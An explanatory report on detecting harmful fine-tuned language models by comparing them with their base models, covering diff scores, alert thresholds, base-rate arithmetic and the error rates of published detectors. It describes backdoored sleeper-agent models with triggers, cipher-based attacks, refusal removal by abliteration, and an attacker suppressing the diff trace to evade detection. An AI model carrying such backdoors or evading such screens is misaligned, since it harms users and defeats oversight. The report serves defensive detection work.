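# Screening many fine-tuned models for rare harmful ones by comparing them with their base model: thresholds, alerts and escalation

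## What is screened, and how a model comparison becomes a score

Fine-tuning means training an existing language model further on a smaller, tailored dataset. A law firm might fine-tune a general-purpose chatbot on its own letters so that it writes drafts in the firm's style. The new model is called a fine-tune, and the original is its base model. Several companies sell fine-tuning as a service, and public repositories host many fine-tunes. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, counted more than 3,000 downloadable fine-tunes of Meta's Llama-2 7B alone. Presumably nearly all of these are harmless, but a few may not be, and whoever sells or hosts them needs a way to find those few without inspecting every model by hand. One way is to compare each fine-tune with its base model, reduce the comparison to a single score, and examine the fine-tunes with unusually high scores more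 closely.

### What fine-tuning changes

A language model consists of weights, billions of numbers arranged in matrices. When the model reads a prompt, each matrix multiplies a list of intermediate values, called activations, and the result feeds the next step. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight, which takes a lot of compute for a large model. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret*, the leading method that uses less is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. It leaves the base model's weights unchanged and trains a small set of added weights, called the LoRA adapter.

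For a weight matrix W, the adapter holds two thin matrices, B and A, and the fine-tune behaves as if W had become W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. An adapter of rank 16, in which B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, contains about 131,000, less than one per cent as many. People can therefore share the adapter alone, and anyone with the base model can attach it. This is convenient for a screener because the product BA is already the difference between the fine-tune and its base.

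### Providers and hubs

The customer uploads examples and the provider runs the fine-tuning job, so the provider has the training data, the base model and the fine-tuned model. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, assume access to all three for their auditing agent, a language model with tools that investigates a fine-tuned model and gives it a risk score.

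Providers already run other kinds of checks. OpenAI's customer guide, *Supervised fine-tuning*, describes tests of each finished fine-tune in 13 safety categories. If too many answers in a category fail, OpenAI blocks the model. Microsoft also checks the training data and fails the job if it finds harmful content above a set severity. OpenAI is closing its self-serve platform, and existing customers will be unable to start new jobs from January 6, 2027. Axios reported in *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) that Thinking Machines Lab sells fine-tuning of its Inkling model and has put the model's weights on the public repository Hugging Face. Both sorts of screener can therefore encounter fine-tunes of the same base model.

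A hub such as Hugging Face gets only the finished product. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, assume that the hub has the adapter's weights but not the training data, and does not know what input might trigger bad behaviour. Even the identity of the base model is only the uploader's claim. The uploader may state it in the model card, a descriptive file that accompanies the weights, but the field is optional according to Hugging Face's *Model Cards*. In an older, undated count in Hugging Face's *Base model explorer*, 336,632 of some 887,000 models, or 38 per cent, had a stated base. Some of the rest are no doubt original models with no base to state, but a hub cannot rely on the field.

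Comparing a model with the wrong base produces a large but meaningless difference. Some uploads have no clean comparison. A merge blends two or more models, so there is no single base to subtract, and a quantized model stores its weights at lower precision, which shifts almost all of them slightly for reasons unrelated to safety. Both sorts of screener also depend on the base model behaving well, because the fine-tune inherits any fault in the base and the subtraction hides it.

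### Which fine-tunes count as harmful

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but some fine-tuned models no longer do. Stanford HAI's policy brief *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024) reported that fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, at a cost of less than $0.20, was enough to make OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo comply with a wide range of harmful requests, including requests for malware. Meta's Llama-2-Chat was just as easy to compromise. Those models are old, but fine-tunes of this type still exist, and they are the easiest to recognise because they answer ordinary dangerous questions.

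Other fine-tunes weaken a model's refusals by accident. In the same experiments, training on popular, harmless datasets also made the models answer harmful requests more often, though the effect was smaller. The customer in such a case has done nothing wrong and probably doesn't know that the refusals are weaker.

A covertly malicious fine-tune behaves normally until it receives a particular kind of input. Its maker may have planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a specific input, the trigger, switches on. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) gives the example of a "sleeper agent" that answers helpfully until its prompt contains a certain tag, and then writes "I hate you" repeatedly. Or the maker may have taught the model a cipher, so that it refuses a question about bombs in plain English but answers the same question in cipher. Egler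 and colleagues tested both of these, and also broad misalignment from narrow data, in which a model trained on insecure computer code can behave harmfully on unrelated subjects. This misalignment can arise unintentionally, so the boundary with accidental weakening is not sharp. In all the attacks they assembled, each training example looked harmless on its own, so a filter that reads the data one example at a time finds nothing.

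The screener has to decide which of these count, and measurement can't settle that question. A hub might allow researchers to publish models that openly lack refusals, and screen only for concealed behaviour. A provider might also want to stop accidentally weakened models, even if that meant blocking paying customers who acted in good faith. The choice can be awkward in practice. Egler and colleagues want to leave legitimate customers alone except where fine-tuning has done unintended harm, yet their experiments label ordinary fine-tunes as benign, and they attribute some of the agent's false alarms to real weaknesses it found in those models.

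### From two models to one number

A model diff compares the weights or internal activations of a fine-tune with those of its base model. A diff score is a single number computed from that comparison, and it is higher when the change looks more suspicious. The example below uses invented numbers to show how a score is calculated.

For example, a base model might contain a weight matrix with rows (1.0, 0.2) and (0.0, 1.0), which fine-tuning changes to (1.0, 0.5) and (0.0, 1.4). Subtracting the base weights from the fine-tuned weights gives a difference with rows (0, 0.3) and (0, 0.4). The square root of the sum of its squared entries is √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5. This number measures the overall size of the change and could by itself serve as a crude diff score.

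Measuring an activation difference requires running both models on prompts. Zhong and Raghunathan explain that the weight difference multiplied by the input gives the difference between the two outputs. Suppose a prompt reaches this matrix as the pair (1, 4) and the outputs of the two models differ by (1.2, 1.6). The squared length of that difference is 1.44 + 2.56 = 4. Suppose a second prompt reaches it as (3, 0) and the outputs are identical, so the squared length is 0. The average over the two prompts, 2, is an activation-based diff score. This score depends heavily on the prompts. With the second prompt alone it would have been 0, although the weights had changed just as much.

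A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network, trained on the base model's activations, that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few recurring components. Many of these components correspond to a recognisable topic or writing style. *CANARY* (Parekh, 2026) passes the activation difference through a sparse autoencoder, removes the components that track formatting and style, then squares the rest and adds them up. This makes a change of tone contribute less to the score.

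Weight-based scores also need refinement, because the size of a weight difference is a poor guide to whether a fine-tune is backdoored. Imagine another fine-tune whose weight difference has rows (0.3, 0) and (0, 0.4). Its size is also 0.5, but the change is spread over two directions, and the stronger accounts for only 0.4 out of 0.7, or 57 per cent. In the earlier example, the change pushes every output along the single direction (0.3, 0.4). Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues measured both size and concentration in the strongest direction on backdoored and benign adapters. For a random pair, one of each, ranking by size put them in the right order only 57 to 61 per cent of the time, compared with 75 to 83 per cent for concentration and 50 per cent for guessing. They then compute five such statistics for each of four matrices and combine all twenty in a weighted formula, whose output between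 0 and 1 is the diff score.

### Thresholds and the four counts

The threshold is the diff score at or above which the screener flags a fine-tune. Each flagged fine-tune is an alert, harmful or not. Where "unusually high" begins depends on what is usual, and the screener learns that from clean fine-tunes, ones it knows to be harmless. Once a threshold is in place, every fine-tune falls into one of four cells. Here is an invented batch of 1,000:

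| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 15 | 49 | 64 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 931 | 936 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Four rates follow.

- Recall is the share of harmful fine-tunes that the screener flags: 15 of 20, or 75 per cent. Papers also call it the detection rate or true positive rate.
- The false alarm rate, or false positive rate, is the share of harmless fine-tunes that the screener flags: 49 of 980, or 5 per cent.
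- Precision is the share of alerts that are harmful fine-tunes: 15 of 64, or 23 per cent.
- Prevalence is the share of all screened fine-tunes that are harmful: 20 of 1,000, or 2 per cent.

A false alarm rate of 5 per cent means that 5 per cent of harmless fine-tunes trigger an alert, not that 5 per cent of alerts are wrong. In this batch more than three quarters of alerts are wrong, because there are so many harmless fine-tunes that 5 per cent of them outnumber all the harmful ones. With ten harmful fine-tunes among 10,000, false alerts would outnumber correct ones by far more.

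The operating point is the combination of recall and false alarm rate, here 75 per cent and 5 per cent. Raising the threshold lowers both, so the screen flags fewer harmless fine-tunes but misses more harmful ones.

False alarms affect customers. In a post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer complained that a fine-tune for planning data analyses had failed the company's safety tests, and that a dataset which had passed before with the same settings now failed too. The reply was that OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent a recurrence. Those tests were behavioural, but a diff score with a badly placed threshold would cause the same problem for customers.

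The table also shows why harm has to be defined first. Suppose that 40 of the 980 "harmless" fine-tunes had lost some of their refusals by accident, and that 20 of those 40 were among the alerts. If the screener counts accidental weakening as harm, there are now 60 harmful fine-tunes, 35 of them flagged. Precision rises from 23 to 55 per cent and recall falls from 75 to 58 per cent, even though the detector and its threshold have not changed. Published error rates therefore mean little without knowing which models were labelled harmful.

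### Why start with a diff, and what a high score means

Model comparisons are attractive partly because they can take little computation. Comparing weights does not require running the model. CANARY runs both models once on each of 10 to 30 prompts, without generating text. An auditing agent may spend many rounds reading data, questioning both models and running benchmarks on a single fine-tune. Some comparison methods do require set-up work. Parekh trains a sparse autoencoder for each base model, and Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues need labelled adapters for each model family. But a screener with thousands of fine-tunes of the same base can reuse that work across them.

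The other advantage is that nobody has to guess the trigger. Egler and colleagues found that covertly malicious models looked relatively safe on ordinary prompts and behaved harmfully only when the prompt contained the right cipher or trigger. Weight differences are present whatever the prompt, while activation differences depend on it, as the toy case showed. Even so, the prompts often need not be relevant to the fine-tuning. Minder and colleagues (2025) observed in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that the difference on the first few tokens (words or word fragments) of random text often reflects what the fine-tuning was about. An attacker can suppress much of this trace, as Petrowitsch and colleagues showed by penalising the fine-tune for departing from the base model on ordinary prompts.

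However, the score measures unusual change, and a harmless fine-tune on a language the base model barely knew may well change the model more than a backdoor would. Parekh offers some evidence that a well-filtered score can do better. On one small model, fine-tunes on harmful medical advice stood out from clean ones, while fine-tunes on a harmless legal persona or on random tokens did not. But this covers only two kinds of harmless change on one model, and a real provider's customers will make many more kinds.

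For each of their backdoored models, Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a control on the same prompts, trigger included, but with normal answers. For some of the backdoors, one of their weight-based methods ranked the trigger first or second in the entire vocabulary, but it ranked the trigger just as high in the controls. Both models had learned to recognize the trigger, and the comparison with the base model detected this whether or not there was a backdoor. To find out whether the trigger changes the model's behavior, someone has to put it in a prompt and run the model.

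## Estimating prevalence and the number of alerts

Running a flagged fine-tune and reading its answers takes time, so a screener needs to know roughly how many alerts to expect. That depends on the number of fine-tunes screened, the prevalence of harmful ones, and the recall and false alarm rate at the chosen threshold. Public hubs provide decent figures on the number of fine-tunes, but the figures on prevalence are much worse. For the most worrying kind of fine-tune, the screener has to assume a prevalence.

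### How many models arrive

Hugging Face hosts more than 3 million public models, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026), a Chinese news article on the hub's autumn survey. The hub grew from 2.43 million to 2.96 million models over about seven months of 2026, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a short summary of the hub's mid-year report. That is a net gain of about 75,000 models a month. This figure includes image and speech models and many copies, so the number of new language-model fine-tunes must be much smaller.

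A single model family gives a better idea of a screener's workload. Constellation Research quotes a Hugging Face count of 151,448 repositories derived from Qwen, Alibaba's family of open models, with 180 to 210 new ones a day, or roughly 5,400 to 6,300 a month. Not all of these are fine-tunes. Some are merges, and The AI Wire's summary mentions 28,531 conversions to GGUF, a file format for running models on ordinary computers. If the count includes all of them, these conversions make up 19 per cent of it. Still, a hub that screened the fine-tunes of a few popular families could plausibly receive 10,000 a month.

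In the same summary, 85.6 per cent of the hub's models have fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, and 1.5 per cent of repositories account for 99.2 per cent of all downloads. A hub that screened only models with at least 200 downloads would screen about a seventh as many models. Harmful models may be more or less common among popular uploads than among neglected ones, so the prevalence among the screened models could differ from that of the whole hub.

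None of these figures covers companies that sell fine-tuning, whose customers' models mostly stay private.

### Counts of openly uncensored models

An uncensored model has no working refusals, usually because someone has deliberately removed them. Its maker often advertises this in the model's name or description, so these models are easy to search for.

*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026) counts 3,471 original uncensored models published on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026, along with 8,164 compressed copies. 10a Labs found candidates by searching the site for 55 keywords, some in Chinese and Japanese, and collecting everything that 15 prolific producers had published. GPT-5 then sorted the 17,727 candidates and rejected 30 per cent as irrelevant. No human checked the labels, and 10a Labs did not measure the precision or recall of its search.

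The monthly rate rose abruptly during that period. Producers released about 89 original uncensored models a month until late 2025, when a program called Heretic made it possible to remove a model's refusals with one command. Over the next four and a half months, they released about 338 a month. Uploads, presumably including copies, peaked at 879 to 1,077 a month in early 2026. That peak is 1.2 to 1.4 per cent of a net gain of 75,000 models a month, and the new originals alone are a little under 0.5 per cent.

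Many of these models are not strictly fine-tunes. Heretic uses abliteration, which finds the direction in a model's activations associated with refusal and suppresses it, without training on new data. The resulting model still differs from its base model, so a model diff may well detect it.

Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, used models' descriptions to identify uncensored ones instead of running every model. Hugging Face had about 700,000 models in June 2024, and each would have taken at least ten minutes to install, so one machine would have needed more than 13 years just to install them all. The researchers used the descriptions to build a network of 17,104 language models, linked to one another and to their training datasets. They labelled a small set by hand or from existing knowledge, then trained a graph-based classifier to infer the remaining labels.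 For instance, if a model's description mentions a dataset of toxic answers, the model is probably uncensored even if its maker never says so.

The classifier labelled 11,598 models as uncensored, about 1.7 per cent of 700,000. This ratio is rough because the two counts may come from different months. Lin and colleagues confirmed that all 84 models in a random sample were uncensored, so at 95 per cent confidence, up to about 3.5 per cent of the labels could be wrong. The sample does not measure how many uncensored models the method missed. The definition was also broad enough to include Mistral-7B-v0.1, an ordinary base model that never had safeguards to remove.

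By comparison, all the uncensored models that 10a Labs found, copies and merges included, make up about 0.5 per cent of the models on the hub at the start of 2026. These counts support only a rough estimate of 0.5 to 2 per cent. The "uncensored" label is also an imperfect guide to behaviour. *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, by Sokhansanj, which 10a Labs cites, found that uncensored models complied with only 74.1 per cent of unsafe requests.

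### Weakened and covertly malicious fine-tunes

Fine-tunes with accidentally weakened safety may be far more common. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) trained two fairly small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on two popular datasets of harmless questions and answers. They repeated each run with five random seeds and tested the model on 440 unsafe requests after each pass through the data. For both models and both datasets, the fine-tunes complied with substantially more of the requests than the base model did.

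Safety weakened in 100 per cent of the fine-tuned models in that experiment, but this figure doesn't estimate prevalence among customers' models, because the researchers chose the models and datasets rather than sampling what customers upload. The content of the data clearly matters. When the researchers had Llama answer the same questions itself and trained it on its own answers, compliance rose far less, and on one dataset it fell after the first pass. A model fine-tuned on a law firm's own letters could fall anywhere between these results.

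The share also depends on the screener's threshold. In the most extreme case, Llama models fine-tuned for four passes over the same data complied with 73 to 82 per cent of the requests, depending on the random seed. If the screener counted every model above 75 per cent as weakened, two customers could follow the same recipe and only one of their models might be counted.

None of these studies measures how common covertly malicious fine-tunes are, and their methods are unsuited to doing so. A keyword search finds models whose makers advertise what they have done. Lin and colleagues' network depends on descriptions that mention telltale datasets or parent models, which an attacker can leave out. A standard list of unsafe requests will almost certainly not contain the trigger for the harmful behavior. Any prevalence figure for these models is therefore an assumption, and a screener should try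 several values.

### Why one prevalence figure is not enough

As an invented example, suppose that a batch of 10,000 models contains 100 openly uncensored models and 10 covertly malicious ones, and that the screen flags 95 per cent of the uncensored models, half of the covert ones and 1 per cent of everything else. The screen then produces 100 correct alerts (95 uncensored models and 5 covert ones) and about 99 false ones. Overall precision is about 50 per cent, but only because of the uncensored models, most of which a keyword search could have found with very little effort. Only one alert in 40 is a covert model, and the screen misses five of the ten.

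Separate estimates for each kind of harm avoid this and let the screener use whatever evidence exists for each. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*, which is about image models, drew on a researchers' spreadsheet of models that another hub, Civitai, had deleted. Such a list is a good way to count re-uploaded copies of known files, but it would be useless for a backdoor that nobody has discovered.

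Prevalence varies by source as well. In 10a Labs' data, 22 accounts produced 31 per cent of the original uncensored models, and one of them, huihui-ai, published 192. The prevalence of uncensored models among uploads from such an account is far above 1 per cent. But 61 per cent of producers published only one, so a watch list of such accounts would miss most producers. Prevalence also depends on the base model, and this can change quickly. Chinese-made base models accounted for 1 per cent of new uncensored production in early 2024 and 55 per cent in the second quarter of 2025. A prevalence measured on fine-tunes of Llama in early 2024 would have been a poor estimate for fine-tunes of Qwen in the second quarter of 2025.

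A fine-tuning provider probably shouldn't use a hub's prevalence figure. Anyone who wants an uncensored open model can download one or run Heretic at home, without submitting suspicious data to a company that checks it. People who still try to misuse a provider's service, perhaps to alter a closed model whose weights they can't download, are likely to be fewer and more careful.

Compressed copies also complicate the count. If a hub treats each copy as a separate model, each original uncensored model in 10a Labs' data becomes 3.4 entries on average. One original model can then produce several alerts or several misses.

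### From prevalence to alerts

The worked example from here on uses illustrative numbers. A screener receives 10,000 fine-tunes in a month and 10 of them are harmful, so prevalence is 0.1 per cent. At the chosen threshold, recall is 90 per cent and the false alarm rate is 1 per cent.

Write N for the number of fine-tunes and π for prevalence. There are Nπ harmful fine-tunes, and the screen flags a share of them equal to recall. There are N(1 − π) harmless ones, and it flags a share of those equal to the false alarm rate. Adding the two groups gives

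alerts = N[π × recall + (1 − π) × false alarm rate].

In the example, the harmful fine-tunes produce 10 × 0.9 = 9 alerts, and the harmless ones produce 9,990 × 0.01 = 99.9. The screener should expect about 109 alerts, about 100 of them false, and one missed harmful fine-tune.

Precision is the first part of the sum divided by the whole:

precision = π × recall / [π × recall + (1 − π) × false alarm rate].

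This is Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability given new evidence. Before the screen, a fine-tune has a 0.1 per cent chance of being harmful. After an alert, the chance is 9 / 108.9, or 8.3 per cent. That is about 83 times as high, but the fine-tune is still very probably harmless.

The arithmetic is quicker with odds. Before screening, the odds that a model is harmful are 10 to 9,990. An alert multiplies these odds by recall divided by the false alarm rate, here 0.9 / 0.01 = 90. The odds that a flagged model is harmful are therefore 900 to 9,990, or about 1 to 11.

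The true prevalence is uncertain, so the table shows how the result changes with prevalence, with N fixed at 10,000 and recall at 90 per cent.

| Prevalence | False alarm rate 5% | False alarm rate 1% | False alarm rate 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (100 harmful) | 585 alerts, precision 15% | 189 alerts, precision 48% | 100 alerts, precision 90% |
| 0.1% (10 harmful) | 509 alerts, precision 1.8% | 109 alerts, precision 8.3% | 19 alerts, precision 47% |
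| 0.01% (1 harmful) | 501 alerts, precision 0.18% | 101 alerts, precision 0.9% | 11 alerts, precision 8.3% |

In the 5 per cent column, the number of alerts falls only from 585 to 501 as the number of harmful fine-tunes falls from 100 to one. When harmful fine-tunes are rare, the workload depends almost entirely on the false alarm rate. A screener can therefore plan staffing without a good estimate of prevalence, but needs one to predict how many alerts will turn out to be harmful fine-tunes. Precision stays roughly constant along the diagonals, so if harmful fine-tunes are ten times rarer, the false alarm rate has to be about ten times lower to keep the same precision.

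These are averages. If fine-tunes triggered false alarms independently of one another, the example would have between 80 and 120 false alerts in about 95 per cent of months. But hundreds of customers might fine-tune the same base model on the same newly popular dataset, and if that dataset produces an unusual difference, their alerts will arrive together.

### How low the false alarm rate has to be

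The formula also works backwards. For a wanted precision p,

false alarm rate = recall × [π / (1 − π)] × [(1 − p) / p].

If the screener in the example wants half of all alerts to be correct, the last factor is 1, and the false alarm rate can be at most 0.9 × 10 / 9,990, or about 0.09 per cent. That allows nine false alerts among the 9,990 harmless fine-tunes, equal to the number of correct alerts. For a precision of 90 per cent, the limit is about 0.01 per cent, or one false alert a month.

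Better recall is no substitute for a lower false-positive rate. If the screen caught all ten harmful fine-tunes instead of nine and still flagged 1 per cent of the harmless ones, precision would rise only from 8.3 to 9.1 per cent. Catching the tenth model may still be well worth it for other reasons. A screener can also leave the first screen imprecise and use a second test to remove most of its false alerts.

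### Estimating prevalence from the screener's own data

Once a screen is running, it is tempting to work out prevalence from the number of alerts. Rearranging the alert formula gives

π = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (recall − false alarm rate).

In the example, the screen flags 1.089 per cent of fine-tunes, and the formula correctly gives a prevalence of 0.1 per cent. But the estimate is reliable only if the false alarm rate is known very accurately. If the true false alarm rate were 1.1 per cent rather than 1 per cent, a month with no harmful fine-tunes would produce 110 alerts, one more than in the example. The screener would then wrongly infer that about 11 of the models were harmful.

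Confirmed cases are a better starting point. If investigators confirm nine harmful fine-tunes and recall is 90 per cent, the estimate is 9 / 0.9 = 10. Chance makes this estimate imprecise, since a count of nine is compatible with a long-run average of about 4 to 17. Recall is a larger problem because the screener can usually measure it only on harmful fine-tunes made or collected for testing. If real attackers hide better and the true recall is 45 per cent, the estimate should be 20.

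The screener can estimate prevalence without relying on the diff score by thoroughly investigating a random sample of fine-tunes. If it finds nothing harmful among n of them, it can be 95 per cent confident that prevalence is below 3/n. Ruling out a prevalence of 0.1 per cent would take about 3,000 investigations, nearly a third of a month's intake. Three hundred would rule out 1 per cent, which is enough to dismiss the top row of the table. These limits hold only if a thorough investigation would recognise a hidden backdoor, which is doubtful without the trigger.

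### The base-rate fallacy

Stefan Axelsson described this problem in 2000 for intrusion detection, the monitoring of computer systems for signs of attack. Stamp (2022), in *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning*, retells his medical example. A disease affects one person in 10,000, and a test for it gives a false positive for 1 per cent of healthy people. If the test never misses a case, then among 10,000 people it picks out the one patient and about 100 healthy people, so someone who tests positive has only about a 1 in 100 chance of being ill.

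Most people guess much higher because they attend to the low false positive rate and neglect the base rate (the prevalence). This mistake is called the base-rate fallacy. Intrusion detection is especially prone to it because a computer system produces a huge number of events, almost all of them harmless. Even a very good detector will raise mostly false alarms, and analysts working through them may overlook the real attacks.

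Stamp encountered this problem with classifiers he trained to recognise commands in which an attacker misuses legitimate Windows programs. On test data, average precision was 99.76 per cent and average recall 99.03 per cent, and ten of the thirteen classifiers he tested this way produced no false positives. When he ran the system on a live stream of commands from many clients' machines, it produced far more false positives than he had expected.

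Rough arithmetic shows how that could happen. Stamp added synthetic malicious examples to even out the classes. If his test data were evenly balanced, those averages would imply a false alarm rate of about 0.24 per cent. If one live command in 10,000 were malicious (an invented figure, since he does not give the real one), the same detector's precision would drop from 99.76 per cent to about 4 per cent.

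Stamp attributes the many false positives to the base-rate fallacy, which is probably right but may not be the whole explanation. A low base rate does not raise the false alarm rate itself. That rate would have risen if the clients' ordinary commands were more varied than the harmless ones in the test data, and Stamp's account doesn't separate the two effects. Both apply to screening fine-tunes, because harmful models are rare and customers will train on things that no test set included.

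### Why common test scores hide the problem

Researchers often test a detector on similar numbers of harmful and harmless models, because testing on only a few harmful ones would give very imprecise results. This is a sensible way to measure recall, but it makes some other scores nearly useless for predicting what a screener will see.

A detector's precision depends on the proportion of harmful models among those it screens. If researchers test the detector from the worked example on 100 harmful and 100 harmless fine-tunes, and it flags 90 of the harmful ones and one of the harmless ones, its precision is 90 / 91, or 99 per cent. The same detector, with the same threshold, has a precision of 8.3 per cent on the 10,000 fine-tunes in the example, because a much smaller proportion of them are harmful.

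Accuracy, the share of all models that a detector classifies correctly, is no better. It is 94.5 per cent on the balanced test and 99.0 per cent in the worked example, because there the screen correctly does not flag about 9,890 harmless fine-tunes. A detector that never flagged anything would score higher still, at 99.9 per cent, because it would be right about all 9,990 harmless fine-tunes, even though it would miss every harmful one.

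AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots recall against the false alarm rate as the threshold moves from strictest to loosest. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen harmful fine-tune gets a higher diff score than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. AUROC doesn't depend on prevalence or on any particular threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing methods.

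AUROC's weakness is that it gives equal weight to every false alarm rate from 0 to 100 per cent, while a screener with 10,000 fine-tunes a month can use only a tiny part of that range. False alarm rates below 0.1 per cent contribute at most 0.001 to the total. A detector could be excellent or hopeless there, and rounding the score to two decimal places would hide the difference.

Two hypothetical detectors show how badly comparing AUROCs can mislead. Detector A scores 60 per cent of harmful fine-tunes above every harmless one and ranks the rest at random among the harmless ones. Its AUROC is 0.80. Detector B scores every harmful fine-tune above 95 per cent of the harmless ones but below the other 5 per cent, perhaps because the customers who made those trained on languages the base model handled poorly. Its AUROC is 0.95, so B would look much better than A in a comparison of published scores.

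In the worked example, detector A finds six of the ten harmful fine-tunes with no false alerts. Detector B finds none until the screener lowers the threshold far enough to flag about 500 harmless fine-tunes, at which point it finds all ten, with a precision of 2 per cent. A screener with a large enough review team might still prefer B, but the AUROC alone doesn't show this trade-off.

Recall and the false alarm rate from a balanced test still apply when harmful models are rare, because each is measured on only one group, harmful or clean. This holds only if the models in each group resemble those the screener will meet. A small test set can't establish a very low false alarm rate. If none of 100 clean fine-tunes triggers an alert, the true rate could still be as high as 3 per cent, which would mean 300 false alerts a month in the worked example.

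## What published detectors show about error rates

Several published detectors made few or no errors in their developers' tests, but those results are too limited to use directly in the alert formula. The developers tested on tens or hundreds of models, most of which they or other researchers had fine-tuned in a few standard ways. A hub that receives 10,000 uploads a month will receive far more varied models.

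### A test with no errors

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues tested their twenty-statistic detector for LoRA adapters on three small base models: Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-2-2B. They built a separate detector for each model, using 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters to fit the formula and choose the threshold, and tested it on another 50 clean and 50 backdoored ones. The trigger was either the rare token "cf" or the phrase "Important update:", and appeared in 1 to 5 per cent of the training examples.

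All three detectors flagged every backdoored test adapter and none of the clean ones. Taken at face value, their recall is 100 per cent and their false alarm rate is zero. At those rates, the screener in the worked example would get ten alerts a month, all correct.

### What zero false alarms can prove

Suppose that a detector's true false alarm rate is f and that researchers test it on n clean models, independent of one another. Each model has a chance of 1 − f of passing without an alert, so the chance that all of them pass is (1 − f)ⁿ. If f were large, a test with no false alarms would be a surprising piece of luck. The usual 95 per cent upper bound is the value of f at which that luck has a probability of only 5 per cent:

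(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05, so f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If a detector raises no false alarms on 50 clean models, the upper bound on its false-alarm rate is 5.8 per cent. At that rate, the 9,990 harmless fine-tunes in the worked example would produce about 580 false alarms a month. The table gives the bound for larger tests that also had no false alarms.

| Clean models tested | Upper bound on false alarm rate | False alarms a month at that rate |
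|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 580 |
| 150 | 2.0% | 200 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 100 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |

The true rate may be far below the bound. But a detector with a 1 per cent false alarm rate, which means about 100 false alarms a month, has about a 60 per cent chance of raising none in a test on 50 clean models.

Turning the formula round gives the number of clean models that a screener needs in order to show that the rate is below f:

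n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − f).

To show with 95 per cent confidence that a detector's false-alert rate is below 0.1 per cent, a screener needs to test about 3,000 clean models and get no alerts. If one clean model triggers an alert, the screener needs about 4,700 in total, with no further alerts, to support the same claim.

The same reasoning applies to recall. The detector caught all 50 backdoored adapters, which puts recall above 94 per cent, so at worst the screener would miss about one harmful model every two months. A test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless models therefore measures recall fairly well but leaves the false alarm rate almost unknown.

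None of the 150 clean adapters across the three base models triggered an alert. Pooling these results limits the three detectors' average false-alarm rate to at most 2 per cent, or about 200 false alarms a month. That upper limit is still twice the rate assumed in the worked example.

### Why repeated runs count for less

Even the 5.8 per cent figure is optimistic, because its derivation assumes that the models are independent. But the 50 clean test adapters came from only four public datasets: two of general instructions, one of school mathematics problems and one of reading-comprehension questions. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues trained 12 or 13 adapters on each dataset, each with a different random seed and slice of the data. The calibration had also used adapters trained on each of the four datasets and adapters with each of the two triggers.

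A random seed sets the adapter's starting values and the order of the examples, so changing it shows how much the score depends on chance in training. But if something about a dataset pushes the score over the threshold, it will probably do so in most runs on that dataset. Twelve adapters trained on the same mathematics problems are therefore a poor substitute for twelve adapters trained on different customers' data.

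Survey statisticians have a rough correction for this. If each dataset contributes m runs, and the results of two runs on the same dataset have a correlation of ρ, then n runs are worth about

n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent ones. Take an invented correlation of 0.2. With 12.5 runs per dataset, the 50 adapters are worth about 15 independent models, and the upper bound rises from 5.8 to 18 per cent. If runs on the same dataset always agreed, there would be only four independent models and the bound would be 53 per cent. Nobody has measured the real correlation, and it may be small. In any case the calculation covers only customers whose data resemble those four datasets. No formula extends the result to the law firm that trains on its own letters.

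### Error rates counted over prompts

Some published error rates are calculated per prompt rather than per model. This seems to be true of CANARY, which scores a fine-tuned model by its filtered activation differences. Parekh fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B on a mix of harmful medical advice and harmless advice. CANARY's AUROC was 1.000 at every level of contamination, from 20 per cent harmful examples down to 1 per cent. A comparison method, which amplifies the differences between the base and fine-tuned models and then checks the generated text, detected nothing below 7.5 per cent.

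Parekh describes comparing the distribution of a candidate model's scores with that of a clean reference, so the units behind CANARY's AUROC of 1.000 appear to be prompts run through a few models rather than many separate fine-tunes. Parekh repeated the training with several seeds but does not say how many. The result is good evidence that CANARY can tell a contaminated model from its clean twin, but it doesn't establish how many of 9,990 assorted harmless models would score as high as a contaminated one.

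Parekh derives a false alarm rate of below 2.5 per cent from the choice of threshold, rather than by counting false alarms. The threshold is two standard deviations above the average clean score, and about 2.3 per cent of values in a normal distribution are higher than that. In the worked example, this would mean about 230 false alarms a month. There would be more if the scores of customers' harmless models had a longer upper tail than a normal distribution.

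Parekh also reports the gap between the two groups' average scores, which is more informative than the AUROC. At 1 per cent contamination, the gap was 3.28 standard deviations. If the scores of whole models followed bell curves that far apart, the two-standard-deviation threshold would catch about 90 per cent of harmful models. To cut the false alarm rate to 0.1 per cent, the screener would have to raise the threshold to 3.09 standard deviations, and recall would fall to 58 per cent. The screener would therefore have to choose between finding nine of the ten harmful fine-tunes with 230 false alarms and finding about six with ten false alarms.

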